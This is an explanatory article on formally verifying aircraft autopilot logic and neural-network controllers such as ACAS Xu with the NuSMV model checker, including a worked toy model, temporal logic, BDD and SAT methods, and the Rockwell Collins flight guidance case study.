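# Formal verification of neural-network controllers in aircraft autopilots and the NuSMV model checker

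## What does an autopilot do, and which parts of it could be learned?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that hardware or software meets a stated requirement in every situation its model allows. Model checking is one branch of it, in which a program called a model checker takes a description of a system and a requirement, and decides whether every possible behaviour of the system satisfies the requirement. NuSMV is a model checker for systems with finitely many states, and aviation engineers have used it for more than twenty years. Miller, Tribble and Heimdahl (2003), in *Proving the Shalls*, applied it to the hand-written logic that decides what a jet's flight automation is doing at any moment.

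Neural networks are harder to verify because their behaviour comes from training rather than from written rules that an engineer can inspect. Trained controllers have begun to fly test aircraft. The properties a proof would have to cover depend on the network's job on board, and therefore on how the autopilot divides its work.

### From the pilot's selection to the control surfaces

In everyday speech, "autopilot" means everything that flies an aircraft while the pilot's hands are off the controls, but avionics engineers divide this work between two systems. The flight guidance system compares the aircraft's measured state (position, speed, attitude) with the desired state and issues pitch and roll commands to reduce the difference. The autopilot, in the narrow sense, moves the control surfaces to carry out those commands. *Flight Guidance System Requirements Specification* (Miller, Tribble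 and colleagues, 2003) describes this arrangement for a typical regional jet. Its model, which the avionics company Rockwell Collins wrote for NASA as a test case for verification tools, is realistic but doesn't describe an actual product. The guidance commands also appear on the pilots' displays, so a pilot can follow them by hand after disengaging the autopilot.

The flight guidance system combines numerical control laws, which compute pitch and roll commands from measurements, with discrete mode logic. The mode logic determines which modes are armed and which are active, and therefore which control laws are in use. A mode is a configuration with its own behaviour. Lateral modes govern roll and include Heading Select, which steers the aircraft to a chosen heading, while vertical modes govern pitch and include Vertical Speed, which holds a chosen rate of climb or descent.

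Suppose an aircraft is flying level at 10,000 feet with the autopilot engaged, and the crew wants 15,000.

1. The pilot dials 15,000 feet into the flight control panel as the preselected altitude, presses the Vertical Speed switch and sets a rate of climb.
2. The mode logic clears the mode that was holding the old altitude and makes Vertical Speed active. A further mode, Altitude Select, is armed: it sends no commands yet, but the system monitors how fast the aircraft is closing on 15,000 feet and works out the best point at which to start levelling off.
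3. At that point the mode logic moves Altitude Select from armed to its capture state. Only one vertical mode may be active at a time, so Vertical Speed drops out. The Altitude Select control law now issues pitch commands for a smooth levelling-off.
4. When the aircraft reaches 15,000 feet, Altitude Select passes from capture to track, and its control law holds the altitude.

Throughout, the autopilot turns the current pitch command into movement of the control surfaces. The pilot has pressed one switch and set two numbers, and the mode logic has selected the modes under rules that can be intricate. Whenever the autopilot is engaged, exactly one lateral and one vertical mode must be active. The vertical approach mode normally cannot become active until the lateral approach mode has, so that the aircraft is lined up with the runway before it follows the glideslope down. Mode logic suits a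 model checker because rules like these concern a finite set of combinations. A control law, however, works on continuous quantities, and its effects depend on how the aircraft moves.

A fault can lie at the boundary between the two parts. *A Formal Methods Approach to the Analysis of Mode Confusion*, by Butler, Miller and colleagues, cites the crash of an Airbus A330 at Toulouse on 30 June 1994. During a test flight with a simulated engine failure, the automation switched unexpectedly into its altitude acquisition mode, the only mode without pitch protection. A model of the mode logic alone does not include pitch protection, so checking it could not have exposed the gap. The paper concludes that formal models must also include information about the control laws.

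### What a neural network computes

The networks in question are mostly feed-forward ReLU networks. Numbers enter at one end and pass through a series of hidden layers to the output, with no loops. Each unit in a hidden layer forms a weighted sum of the values in the layer before, adds a constant, and applies the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative one with zero. With the input written as h₀ and k hidden layers,

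$$h_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_i h_{i-1} + b_i)\quad (i = 1,\dots,k), \qquad y = W_{k+1} h_k + b_{k+1}$$

Here the matrices W hold the weights, the vectors b hold the constants, and y is the output. Training adjusts W and b until the outputs fit the training data. After that, W and b normally stay fixed, and the network is an ordinary mathematical function.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) uses a small example network with one input, two hidden units and one output. If the hidden units compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and the output is the first minus the second, the network returns its own input, so 3 gives 3 − 0 = 3 and −2 gives 0 − 2 = −2. This is easy to see with two hidden units, but nobody can tell what a network with three hundred computes by reading its weights.

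### Where a network could go, and what has flown

The most direct use of a neural network in an autopilot is as a control law that turns measurements into commands. A network can also drive an advisory system, which picks one of a few recommendations for the crew or another system to carry out. In perception, a network might use a camera image of a runway to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline, and a conventional control law would then steer using that estimate. Proof is difficult there, whatever the network's size, because no formula defines which images show a runway three metres to the left. A network can also serve as an adaptive element that corrects a conventional control law and keeps changing its weights in flight, for example to compensate for damage. A proof about the weights at take-off would not cover these later changes. Mode logic seems the least promising place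 for a network because it is already a finite set of rules, which engineers want to be able to read.

Recent flights of learned controllers have been military trials. *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the Swedish manufacturer Saab put an AI agent in control of a Gripen E fighter during air-combat scenarios beyond visual range. The agent had learned in simulation, according to *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* (Halldale, 2026). *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) describes trials in the United States in which AI agents flew the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 used as a test aircraft, through 27 intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights, using data from an infrared sensor.

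In July 2026 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA (2026), announced flights of an AI agent on an F-16 from the standard fleet. Engineers added an interface to the flight controls without changing the jet's core software, so the agent takes the place of the pilot, not of the existing flight software. A human pilot stays in the cockpit to monitor the agent and can take over with a switch. DARPA does not explain how the agent computes its commands, and "AI software" need not mean that a trained network moves the controls. The same caution applies to the flight covered in *FQ-44A Fury* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026), in which two uncrewed FQ-44A aircraft flew coordinated combat manoeuvres on 26 October 2026 with the company Shield AI's Hivemind software. These flights show that such agents can fly a fighter in a supervised trial, but they are still far from being certified autopilots.

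### ACAS Xu, the standard test case

Verification researchers have mostly worked on ACAS Xu, the version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X for unmanned aircraft. It is far smaller than a fighter agent. *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, a tutorial for the CAISAR verification platform, calls it a de facto benchmark because it has few inputs and a well-defined meaning.

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system, not an autopilot. When another aircraft (the intruder) comes near an unmanned aircraft (the ownship), the system recommends a turn to the ownship's remote pilot. In *Neuro-Symbolic Behavior Trees (NSBTs) and Their Verification*, Serbinowska, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2025) say it is meant to prevent near midair collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. The system has five advisories: clear of conflict, weak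 left and weak right (turns of 1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (3 degrees per second). It chooses among them based on seven quantities.

| Quantity | Meaning | Role in the network version |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance to the intruder | network input |
| θ | direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | network input |
| ψ | intruder's heading, relative to the ownship's | network input |
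| v_own | speed of the ownship | network input |
| v_int | speed of the intruder | network input |
| τ | time until loss of vertical separation | selects the network (9 values, 0 to 100 seconds) |
| a_prev | previous advisory | selects the network (5 values) |

The system began as a lookup table. Its designers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to new situations with known probabilities and penalties, and computed a score for every advisory at every point of a grid over the seven quantities. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the full table took hundreds of gigabytes. Reducing the number of grid points by a factor of 180 still left 120 million with five scores each, or more than 2 gigabytes, too much for the computers already certified for aircraft. Certifying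 new hardware is slow and expensive, so the researchers looked for a representation smaller than about 120 megabytes. Decision trees of up to 100 megabytes disagreed with the table about which advisory to give in more than 6 per cent of states. A single neural network with roughly 600,000 parameters disagreed in 2.02 per cent and needed only 2.4 megabytes.

That network was fifty times slower than a table lookup, and ACAS Xu may have to handle thirty intruders within one second. Julian and colleagues therefore split the table by previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation, and trained one small network on each of the 5 × 9 = 45 pieces. Only the network for the current combination has to run, which brought the running time back to that of the table. Their 2018 networks have 45 units in each hidden layer. The networks that became the benchmark, which Katz and colleagues used,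 each have six hidden layers of 50 units, or 300 ReLUs in total. Each takes five inputs and produces five scores, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has 13,305 weights and constants, which is very few by current standards.

In ten million simulated encounters, the final networks of Julian and colleagues had nearly the same probability of a near midair collision as the table they were trained to copy (1.451 × 10⁻⁴ against 1.472 × 10⁻⁴). The match looks much worse state by state. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compares five of the 45 benchmark networks with the tables. Where the table's advisory was clear of conflict, the networks agreed in 92 to 99 per cent of states, but where it was a turn, they agreed in only 57 to 70 per cent. Part of that gap may come from the tables, because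 Boniol and colleagues used ones with ten values of τ, where the networks have nine, and with nearly four times as many grid points as the 2018 table. Even so, average agreement can be misleading, because states that need no action fill most of the grid and can hide errors in the states that do.

The argument that networks save memory has also weakened. Boniol and colleagues stored the tables' advisories exactly, as binary decision diagrams, which are compressed graphs for Boolean functions that NuSMV also uses. This shrank each 944-megabyte table to between 1.8 and 2.8 megabytes. However, the diagrams keep only the winning advisory, and ACAS Xu needs the discarded scores to weigh several intruders at once. A hybrid design called a safety net keeps the networks but falls back on the tables where the networks cannot be trusted. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes how engineers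 divide the input space into boxes and use a verification tool to check whether the network's possible advisories in each box are consistent with the table's.

### Testing and proof

Katz and colleagues note that earlier certification work on ACAS Xu included 1.5 million simulated encounters, and that this cannot rule out faulty behaviour. The five inputs vary continuously, so a network that is right at two neighbouring test points may still be wrong somewhere between them. Butler and colleagues had made a similar case for hand-written guidance software, whose combinations of inputs and states are finite but too numerous to test in practice. Formal verification covers every case at once. It produces either a proof or a counterexample, which is a concrete input or run that violates the property. The proof covers only the properties that someone wrote down, and Butler and colleagues add that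 nothing guarantees the list is complete or correctly stated.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether a property holds. A sound but incomplete verifier may return "unknown", which is inconvenient but safe, whereas an unsound one may certify a dangerous controller. Completeness is less useful when time is short, because a timeout is not evidence that the property is true or false. In the CAISAR tutorial, the verifier Marabou reached a ten-minute limit on one ACAS Xu property that another verifier, nnenum, proved within the same limit.

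An open-loop property concerns only the network and requires its output to meet some condition for every input in a given set. For example, the network must advise a strong right turn whenever an intruder is near and approaching from the left. A closed-loop property concerns how the network and the aircraft behave together over time, for example that two aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other. To check it, the model must also contain the aircraft's positions and update them after each advisory, as Serbinowska and colleagues do in one of their two models of ACAS Xu. Neither kind of result implies the other. A network might satisfy every open-loop property on a list and still steer into a collision by alternating between left and right turns that each seemed reasonable when issued. It might also violate an open-loop property only at inputs that never occur in a real encounter.

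## How does NuSMV decide whether a controller meets its requirements?

A proof that covers every case needs an exact description of the cases. For NuSMV, an engineer supplies this description as a transition system, which consists of a set of states, the initial ones among them, and the allowed steps between states. Cimatti, Clarke and colleagues, in *NuSMV*, treat it as a tuple:

$$M = \langle S, I, T, L \rangle, \qquad I \subseteq S, \qquad T \subseteq S \times S$$

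Here S is the finite set of states and I is the set of initial states. T contains every pair (s, s′) such that the system can step from s to s′, and L lists the basic statements that are true in each state, such as "the autopilot is on". A run starts in I and follows T, and it never ends because every state must have at least one successor. Time is only a count of steps unless the engineer adds a variable for seconds.

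### A small autopilot as a transition system

A toy mode logic with a single mode is enough to show the method. Its autopilot is on or off, and its heading mode is selected or not. At the start the autopilot is off and heading mode is not selected. The pilot has two switches, and the designer has written three rules:

- The autopilot switch turns the autopilot on if it is off, and off if it is on.
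- The heading switch selects or deselects heading mode, but only while the autopilot is off.
- Engaging the autopilot selects heading mode if it was not selected before.

The last rule is there because an engaged autopilot needs a lateral mode to follow. The requirement is that heading mode is selected whenever the autopilot is on. In NuSMV's input language, the model and the requirement look like this:

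```
MODULE main
IVAR
  ap_switch  : boolean;
  hdg_switch : boolean;
VAR
  ap  : boolean;     -- autopilot on?
  hdg : boolean;     -- heading mode selected?
DEFINE
  engaging := !ap & ap_switch;
ASSIGN
  init(ap)  := FALSE;
  init(hdg) := FALSE;
  next(ap)  := ap xor ap_switch;
  next(hdg) := case
    engaging & !hdg  : TRUE;
    !ap & hdg_switch : !hdg;
    TRUE             : hdg;
  esac;
CTLSPEC AG (ap -> hdg)
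```

The two variables under `VAR` make up the state, so the model has four states. The switches under `IVAR` are inputs. `init` sets a variable's first value, and `next` uses the values before a step to compute the variable's value after it. A `case` expression returns the result from the first line whose condition is true. All assignments take effect simultaneously, so `hdg` on the right-hand side always means the old value. `DEFINE` names an expression without adding anything to the state.

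The model does not assign values to the switches, so NuSMV explores all four combinations of presses at every step. The table below lists the resulting steps. The first digit of each state represents the autopilot and the second represents heading mode, so 01 means the autopilot is off and heading mode is selected.

| State | No switch | Heading switch | Autopilot switch | Both switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
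| 00 | 00 | 01 | 11 | 11 |
| 01 | 01 | 00 | 11 | 10 |
| 11 | 11 | 11 | 01 | 01 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 00 | 00 |

Every NuSMV variable has finitely many possible values. It can be a Boolean, an enumeration such as {off, armed, active}, a bounded integer or a fixed-size array of these. Larger models consist of modules, which an engineer writes once and can reuse. *NuSMV 2.7 Tutorial* (Cavada, Cimatti and colleagues) builds a three-bit counter from three copies of a one-bit cell.

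To keep assignments consistent, a model may assign each variable only once, and a variable's value may not depend on itself within the same step (Bozzano, Cavada and colleagues, 2019, *nuXmv 2.0.0 User Manual*). Any set of assignments that obeys both restrictions has at least one solution. Engineers can also constrain the initial states and the steps directly with the keywords `INIT` and `TRANS`, but contradictory constraints can leave a state with no successor.

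The manual illustrates the danger with a small model that has one Boolean variable s and a constraint that allows a step only when s is true, so the state in which s is false is a dead end. The BDD-based engine reports a proof that s is always true, because it checks only infinite runs. The satisfiability-based engine returns a counterexample consisting of the dead-end state alone. An engineer who ran only the BDD-based engine would have a proof that resulted from a mistake in the model. NuSMV therefore has a command that checks whether every state has a successor.

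### Requirements in temporal logic

The requirement at the end of the model is a formula in CTL (Computation Tree Logic), but NuSMV also accepts LTL (Linear Temporal Logic). CTL treats the future as a tree that branches wherever the system has several possible next states, while LTL describes one run at a time. In CTL, the letter A means "on every run from here". LTL has no such letter, but NuSMV reports an LTL formula as true only if every run from every initial state satisfies it.

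| CTL | LTL | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| AG p | G p | p is true now and at every later step |
| AX p | X p | p is true at the next step |
| AF p | F p | p is true now or at some later step |

The heading requirement is AG (ap → hdg) in CTL and G (ap → hdg) in LTL, and the two are equivalent for a formula this simple. Operators can be nested, as in AG (ap ∧ hdg → AX hdg), which means that whenever the autopilot is on and heading mode is selected, heading mode is still selected one step later, whatever the pilot presses. The toy model satisfies this formula because both possible successors of state 11 have heading mode selected.

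CTL also has the letter E, for "on at least one run". AG EF ¬ap means that the pilot can always turn the autopilot off, but doesn't have to. LTL cannot express this, because it cannot refer to a run that the system could have taken but did not. However, LTL can express some fairness conditions that CTL cannot. Cimatti and colleagues give the example that a process that is able to execute infinitely often does execute infinitely often.

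There is also a practical difference for requirements about switches. A CTL formula may not mention input variables, but an LTL formula may. To require that the heading switch works while the autopilot is off, an engineer could write

$$G\,(\neg ap \wedge \neg ap\_switch \wedge hdg\_switch \wedge \neg hdg \rightarrow X\, hdg)$$

or declare the switches as ordinary state variables and stay with CTL.

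A safety property requires that something bad never happens, so a finite run that ends in a bad state is enough to refute it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. No finite run can refute it, because the good event might still come later. Its counterexample has to be an infinite run, which in a finite model takes the form of a lasso, a run that enters a loop and repeats it forever.

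In the toy model, the liveness property AF ap is false because the pilot may never touch the autopilot switch. The counterexample is the loop from 00 to itself. The tutorial by Cavada and colleagues gives a less obvious example, in which two processes share a resource. NuSMV proves that they never hold it at the same time, but refutes the property that a process that requests the resource eventually gets it. In the counterexample, the second process repeatedly takes and releases the resource, and the first process runs only while the second is holding it. This happens even though a fairness constraint guarantees that each process runs infinitely often.

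A requirement that the controller respond "eventually" is weak for an aircraft, since a response after ten minutes would satisfy it. NuSMV therefore has bounded versions of the CTL operators, which let an engineer require a response within four steps. A requirement with a deadline is a safety property again, because a finite run that misses the deadline is enough to violate it.

### Computing the reachable states

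The formula AG (ap → hdg) is true if no reachable state has the autopilot on and heading mode deselected. NuSMV can find the reachable states in rounds. It starts with the initial states and repeatedly adds every state that is one step away:

$$R_0 = I, \qquad R_{k+1} = R_k \cup \{\, s' : (s,s') \in T \text{ for some } s \in R_k \,\}$$

R_k contains the states that the system can reach in at most k steps. If a round adds no states, so that R_{k+1} = R_k, no later round can add any either. R_k is then a fixed point and contains exactly the reachable states. The rounds must end because S is finite and every round except the last adds at least one state.

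In the toy model, R₀ contains only 00. One step from there leads to 00, 01 or 11, so R₁ has three states, all of which satisfy the requirement. The next round adds 10, which violates it. For a plain invariant such as this one, NuSMV can test each R_k as soon as it has computed it, and then stops here and traces the path back to the start:

| Step | Autopilot | Heading mode | The pilot presses |
|---|---|---|---|
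| 0 | off | not selected | heading switch |
| 1 | off | selected | both switches |
| 2 | on | not selected | |

At step 1 the autopilot is off, so the heading switch works and deselects heading mode. The engagement rule should prevent the result, but it reads the mode's old value, "selected", and does nothing. Each rule is reasonable alone, and the fault appears only when both apply in the same step, so testing one switch at a time would never find it.

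The engineer could assume that nobody presses both switches in the same computing cycle and add this assumption to the model with the constraint `TRANS !(ap_switch & hdg_switch)`. The requirement would then hold, but the proof would depend on the assumption, so the switch hardware or other software would have to enforce it.

A better repair is to make the engagement rule read the new value of the mode, after the heading switch has had its effect. The model cannot use `next(hdg)` to compute `next(hdg)`, because the value would then depend on itself. A definition for the intermediate value avoids the circle:

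```
DEFINE
  new_hdg := hdg xor (!ap & hdg_switch);
ASSIGN
  next(hdg) := case
    engaging & !new_hdg : TRUE;
    TRUE                : new_hdg;
  esac;
```

These lines replace the old assignment to `next(hdg)`. Pressing both switches in state 01 now leads to 11 instead of 10, and all other steps from reachable states stay the same.

| Round | Reading the old value | Reading the new value |
|---|---|---|
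| R₀ | 00 | 00 |
| R₁ | 00, 01, 11 | 00, 01, 11 |
| R₂ | 00, 01, 11, 10 | 00, 01, 11 |

With the new rule, the reachable set stops growing at three states. State 10 still exists in the model, but no run leads to it, so NuSMV reports that the requirement is true. The requirement holds for runs of any length and any sequence of presses, although the computation took only two rounds.

For general CTL formulas, NuSMV works backwards from the states that satisfy a condition. AG p is equivalent to ¬EF ¬p, which means that no run reaches a state where p is false. NuSMV computes EF q by starting with the states that satisfy q and adding predecessors until the set stops growing. This gives the smallest set Z, or least fixed point, that satisfies

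$$Z = q \cup \{\, s : (s,s') \in T \text{ for some } s' \in Z \,\}$$

In the old version of the toy model, the search starts at 10, adds 01, and then adds 00 and 11. The result includes the initial state 00, so AG (ap → hdg) is false. In the new version, 10 has no predecessor except itself, so the search stops immediately without reaching 00.

NuSMV checks AF p by shrinking a set of states instead of growing one. AF p is false if some run avoids p forever, so NuSMV starts with all the states where p is false and repeatedly removes those with no successor left in the set. The remaining states form a greatest fixed point. For AF ap, the starting set {00, 01} loses no states, because each can step to itself. The set contains the initial state, so AF ap is false.

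NuSMV cannot always give a counterexample to a false CTL formula. If AG EF ¬ap were false, the model could reach a state from which no run ever turned the autopilot off, and no single run can show that. NuSMV can always give a counterexample when an AG formula like the heading requirement is false.

### Storing sets of states as BDDs

Four states fit in a small table, but each added Boolean variable doubles the number of states, so forty variables allow about a trillion. Early model checkers listed states one by one, in a list or table that *Symbolic Model Checking* (Burch, Clarke and colleagues, 1992) describes as growing in proportion to the number of states. A symbolic model checker instead stores a formula for the whole set.

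The three reachable states of the repaired model are exactly those that satisfy ¬ap ∨ hdg. A binary decision diagram represents this Boolean function as a graph of yes-or-no tests. The first test checks ap. If ap is false, the state is in the set, with no further test. If ap is true, a second test checks hdg, and the state is in the set only if hdg is true. The diagram has two test nodes. It stays small because it stores identical parts of the graph only once and omits tests that don't affect the result.

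Once the order of the variables is fixed, every Boolean function has exactly one such reduced diagram. NuSMV can therefore compare two diagrams to check whether the reachable set has stopped growing, without listing any states. In the toy example, the reachable set and the requirement ap → hdg have the same diagram because their formulas are equivalent.

The transition relation is a Boolean function too, over two copies of the variables. The copy x holds the values before a step, and x′ the values after it. NuSMV finds all the successors of a set R at once:

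$$\mathrm{Next}(x') = \exists x\,\bigl(R(x) \wedge T(x,x')\bigr)$$

This formula selects the steps that begin in R, then discards the old values and keeps the new ones. The size of a diagram depends on how regular the set is, not on how many states it contains. In the run that Cimatti and colleagues print for the three-bit counter, the initial set has one state and a diagram of size 4. The final set has all eight states, but its diagram has size 1 because every state belongs to the set, so no tests are needed.

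The order of the variables can decide whether a diagram fits in memory. Suppose that a step leaves n Boolean variables unchanged. The transition relation for this step is

$$(x_1 \leftrightarrow x'_1) \wedge (x_2 \leftrightarrow x'_2) \wedge \dots \wedge (x_n \leftrightarrow x'_n)$$

With the order x₁, x′₁, x₂, x′₂ and so on, the diagram finishes comparing each pair before it starts the next, so it needs only 3 test nodes per pair, or 3n in total. If all the old values come before all the new ones, the diagram needs a separate branch for every combination of old values, because each must be kept until the matching new value is tested. This takes 3 · 2ⁿ − 3 test nodes. For twenty variables, the first order gives 60 nodes and the second gives 3,145,725.

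NuSMV therefore places each variable's old and new copies next to each other. By default, the variables follow their order in the modules, but the user can supply another order or turn on automatic reordering. NuSMV can also keep the transition relation as a list of small diagrams, because a single diagram for the whole relation is often too large to build. These measures help with mode logic, whose rules mostly connect a few variables at a time. Some functions have very large diagrams whatever the variable order, which is one reason neural networks are difficult for NuSMV.

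*Symbolic model checking: 10^20 states and beyond* (Burch, Clarke and colleagues, 1990) showed that the method could handle systems with more than 10^20 states. Before NuSMV existed, researchers had also used it to verify part of a preliminary specification of TCAS II, the collision avoidance system on most commercial aircraft in the United States.

### Bounded model checking

NuSMV can also look for a counterexample of a fixed length without computing the reachable set. It writes out k steps of the system as one large Boolean formula and passes the formula to a satisfiability (SAT) solver, a program that looks for values of the variables that make a formula true. For an invariant P, the formula is

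$$I(s_0) \wedge \bigwedge_{i=0}^{k-1} T(s_i, s_{i+1}) \wedge \bigvee_{i=0}^{k} \neg P(s_i)$$

The formula is true if s₀ is an initial state, each state follows from the one before it, and at least one state violates P. Any solution is a counterexample. If the solver finds none, no run of up to k steps violates P. NuSMV tries k = 0, then 1, 2 and so on.

For the old version of the toy model, the formulas for k = 0 and k = 1 have no solution. The formula for k = 2 has ten Boolean variables, two for each of the three states and two switches for each of the two steps. Of the 1,024 ways to assign them, exactly one makes the formula true.

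| Variable | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ap | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| hdg | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| hdg_switch | 1 | 1 | |
| ap_switch | 0 | 1 | |

This is the same run that the fixed-point search found. The search tries short runs first, so the counterexample is as short as possible and easier for an engineer to understand. For a liveness property, the formula also requires the last state to equal an earlier one, so that the run forms a lasso.

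If the search reaches its maximum length (ten steps by default) without finding a counterexample, it has not determined whether the requirement holds. In the repaired toy model, runs of length 1 already reach every reachable state, but the bounded search doesn't detect this, so NuSMV could keep trying longer runs indefinitely.

Induction can turn the bounded search into a proof. The solver checks that P is true in every initial state and that no step leads from a state where P is true to one where it is false. If both checks succeed, P is always true. The repaired model passes immediately. The old version fails because of the step from 01 to 10.

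A property can be true even if induction fails to prove it, because the state that breaks the induction may be unreachable. Cavada and colleagues illustrate this in their tutorial with a variable y that can hold values from 0 to 15 but only counts from 0 to 7 before returning to 0. The property "y is at most 12" is true, but induction fails because 12 satisfies the property and steps to 13, even though y never reaches 12. Induction succeeds for the stronger property "y is at most 7", since 7 steps to 0, and this implies the weaker property.

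NuSMV can also prove the original property without such help, using a complete method called k-induction. It assumes that P has been true in k different states in a row and then checks the next one. In the counter, 13 can only follow 12, which can only follow 11, and so on back to 8, which has no predecessor. At most five permitted states can therefore come before 13, so a violation is impossible after six in a row, and NuSMV reports a proof at that length.

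*NuSMV 2* (Cimatti, Clarke and colleagues, 2002) describes BDDs and SAT solvers as complementary, because they often solve different classes of problem. Both benefit from cone-of-influence reduction, which NuSMV can apply beforehand to drop every variable that cannot affect the property. For a property about heading mode, it might drop most of the vertical modes.

### From SMV to nuXmv

Model checking is older than the symbolic methods. Clarke and Lerda, in *Model Checking*, credit it to Clarke and Emerson in 1981 and, independently, to Queille and Sifakis in 1982. Kenneth McMillan, one of the researchers behind the 10²⁰-state result, then wrote SMV, the first model checker to use BDDs, at Carnegie Mellon University. Carnegie Mellon and the research institute IRST in Trento, Italy, rebuilt it as NuSMV, first released in 1999. They kept the input language almost unchanged but added a modular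 structure, an interactive mode and support for LTL. NuSMV 2 followed in November 2001 with bounded model checking and an open-source licence.

Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK), also in Trento, now maintains NuSMV. The current version, 2.7.1, is a minor release from September 2025 that fixes a compilation problem on macOS, according to FBK's *Version 2.7.1* (2025). Most new development goes into NuSMV's successor, nuXmv, and FBK's *Version 2.7.0* (2024) asks NuSMV users to consider switching. FBK's *Release notes* date the first official nuXmv release to February 2014. The latest version is 2.2.0, and its programming documentation is dated 2 April 2026.

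| | NuSMV | nuXmv |
|---|---|---|
| Current version | 2.7.1 | 2.2.0 |
| Variables | finitely many values | also unbounded integers and real numbers |
| Solvers | BDDs and SAT | also SMT |
| Ways to prove an invariant | fixed point, k-induction | also interpolation, IC3 and abstraction |
| Licence | open source, commercial use allowed | program files only, for academic or non-commercial use |

An aircraft manufacturer can build NuSMV into its own tools without asking permission, but it cannot use nuXmv commercially under the public licence. Companies have still used nuXmv. Cavada, Cimatti and colleagues report in *The nuXmv Symbolic Model Checker* that it was one of the verification engines at Rockwell Collins, which made the flight guidance model for NASA.

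With real numbers, a model can include a control law as well as mode logic. A SAT solver cannot handle real numbers, so nuXmv uses an SMT solver, which decides whether formulas containing arithmetic can be satisfied. The formulas for bounded model checking and induction keep the same structure but can now contain terms such as "altitude + 0.5 × climb rate". Version 2.1.0, released in November 2024, added more nonlinear operations, including square roots and several trigonometric functions, which often appear in equations of aircraft motion.

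IC3, which Aaron Bradley published in 2011, has become especially important among the newer algorithms. It automates the strengthening that a person had to do in the example with the counter, where proving "at most 12" required the stronger "at most 7". IC3 uses the solver to check only single steps and never writes out long runs. When it finds a state that satisfies the property but can lead to a violation, it tries to show that the system cannot reach that state and to derive a general condition that excludes it and similar states. It stops when the collected conditions are strong enough for induction, or when it traces a violation back to an initial state, which gives a counterexample.

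Interpolation is another way to prove that a requirement holds. When a bounded search finds no counterexample, interpolation uses the solver's reasoning to derive an overestimate that includes every reachable state. Abstraction replaces exact numbers with a few facts about them, such as whether the altitude is above 10,000 feet, and adds more facts when the simplified model produces a false alarm.

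The fixed-point computation may never end if the system has infinitely many states. Suppose a control law starts with an altitude error of 100 feet and halves it at every step. The reachable errors are 100, 50, 25, 12.5 and so on, and each round adds a new one. Induction still proves in a single step that the error stays between 0 and 100 feet, because half of any number in that range is also in it. Other properties of infinite systems have no such easy proof, and nuXmv may run forever without an answer. Cavada and colleagues acknowledge in the nuXmv paper that the tool's methods for these systems are incomplete in general, but they guarantee that the search eventually finds a counterexample if there is a lasso-shaped one, meaning a path that ends in a repeating loop.

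## What has NuSMV checked in hand-written flight software, and what did it find?

Mode logic has finitely many states, so NuSMV's search must eventually end, but it could take longer than any project lasts. Rockwell Collins, the University of Minnesota and NASA's Langley Research Center tried NuSMV on the flight guidance model that Rockwell Collins had written for NASA. In *Proving the Shalls*, Miller and colleagues report that they translated all 281 English requirements into CTL and that NuSMV checked them in less than an hour on a 2 GHz Pentium 4. The title refers to the word "shall", which engineers conventionally use in requirements. Rockwell Collins later used NuSMV on commercial cockpit software and on the flight software of an unmanned aircraft.

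### The flight guidance study

The engineers wrote the mode logic in RSML-e, a specification language that people can read without training in computer science. The model was about 160 pages long and had 41 input variables, 16 small state machines that run in step, and 29 outputs. The Minnesota team wrote a program to translate the model into NuSMV's language, so NuSMV checked the same model that the engineers reviewed and simulated, not a separate one built by hand.

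The system has two identical sides, one for each pilot. In most modes only one side is active, while the other copies its state and serves as a backup. Each pilot's display can show the guidance commands as cues and label the modes that are armed or active.

All the requirements fitted one of two CTL forms. One was AG p, the form of the toy autopilot's heading requirement. For example, when this side is active, the mode labels must be on exactly when either pilot's guidance cues are on or the autopilot is engaged. With shortened variable names, the formula is

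$$AG\,\bigl(active \rightarrow (labels \leftrightarrow (cues \vee other\_cues \vee ap))\bigr)$$

The form AG (p → AX q) describes how the system changes in one step. One requirement was that engaging the autopilot must switch on this side's guidance cues if they were off:

$$AG\,\bigl((\neg cues \wedge \neg ap) \rightarrow AX\,(ap \rightarrow cues)\bigr)$$

Both forms express safety properties. The study did not need an "eventually" operator, because the model computes each step as a whole and every requirement concerned a single state or a single step.

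Numbers were the main obstacle. Representing an altitude of up to 50,000 feet in whole feet takes 16 Boolean variables, and the mode logic compared altitudes to decide when to capture the preselected one. With a few such integers and some timers in the model, NuSMV could not finish most of the checks. Improvements to the translator solved the timer problem. To solve the integer problem, the engineers spent a few hours moving each comparison out of the mode logic by hand, so that the logic received only the true-or-false result.

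NuSMV treats the result of each replaced comparison as a free input that can change at any step, so it also explores combinations that no flight could produce, such as an aircraft that is above 18,000 feet and below 10,000 feet at once. A requirement that holds for all combinations also holds for the possible ones, so proofs of safety properties carry over to the original logic. However, a counterexample may be physically impossible, and NuSMV does not check the comparisons themselves. Checking the mode logic would not have exposed a wrong sign in the capture formula, for example. Miller and colleagues warn that the method worked because there were so few comparisons. Other kinds of software may have too many to replace reliably by hand.

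*Software Safety Analysis of a Flight Guidance System* (Tribble, Miller and Lempia, 2004) describes six versions of the model, in increasing size. The engineers extended each version only after it satisfied its requirements.

| Version | Additions | Properties | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Roll Hold, Heading Select, guidance cues | 29 | seconds |
| 1 | Pitch Hold, Vertical Speed | 47 | seconds |
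| 2 | Altitude Hold, autopilot, choice of flying pilot | 76 | seconds |
| 3 | synchronisation between the two sides | 122 | just over a minute |
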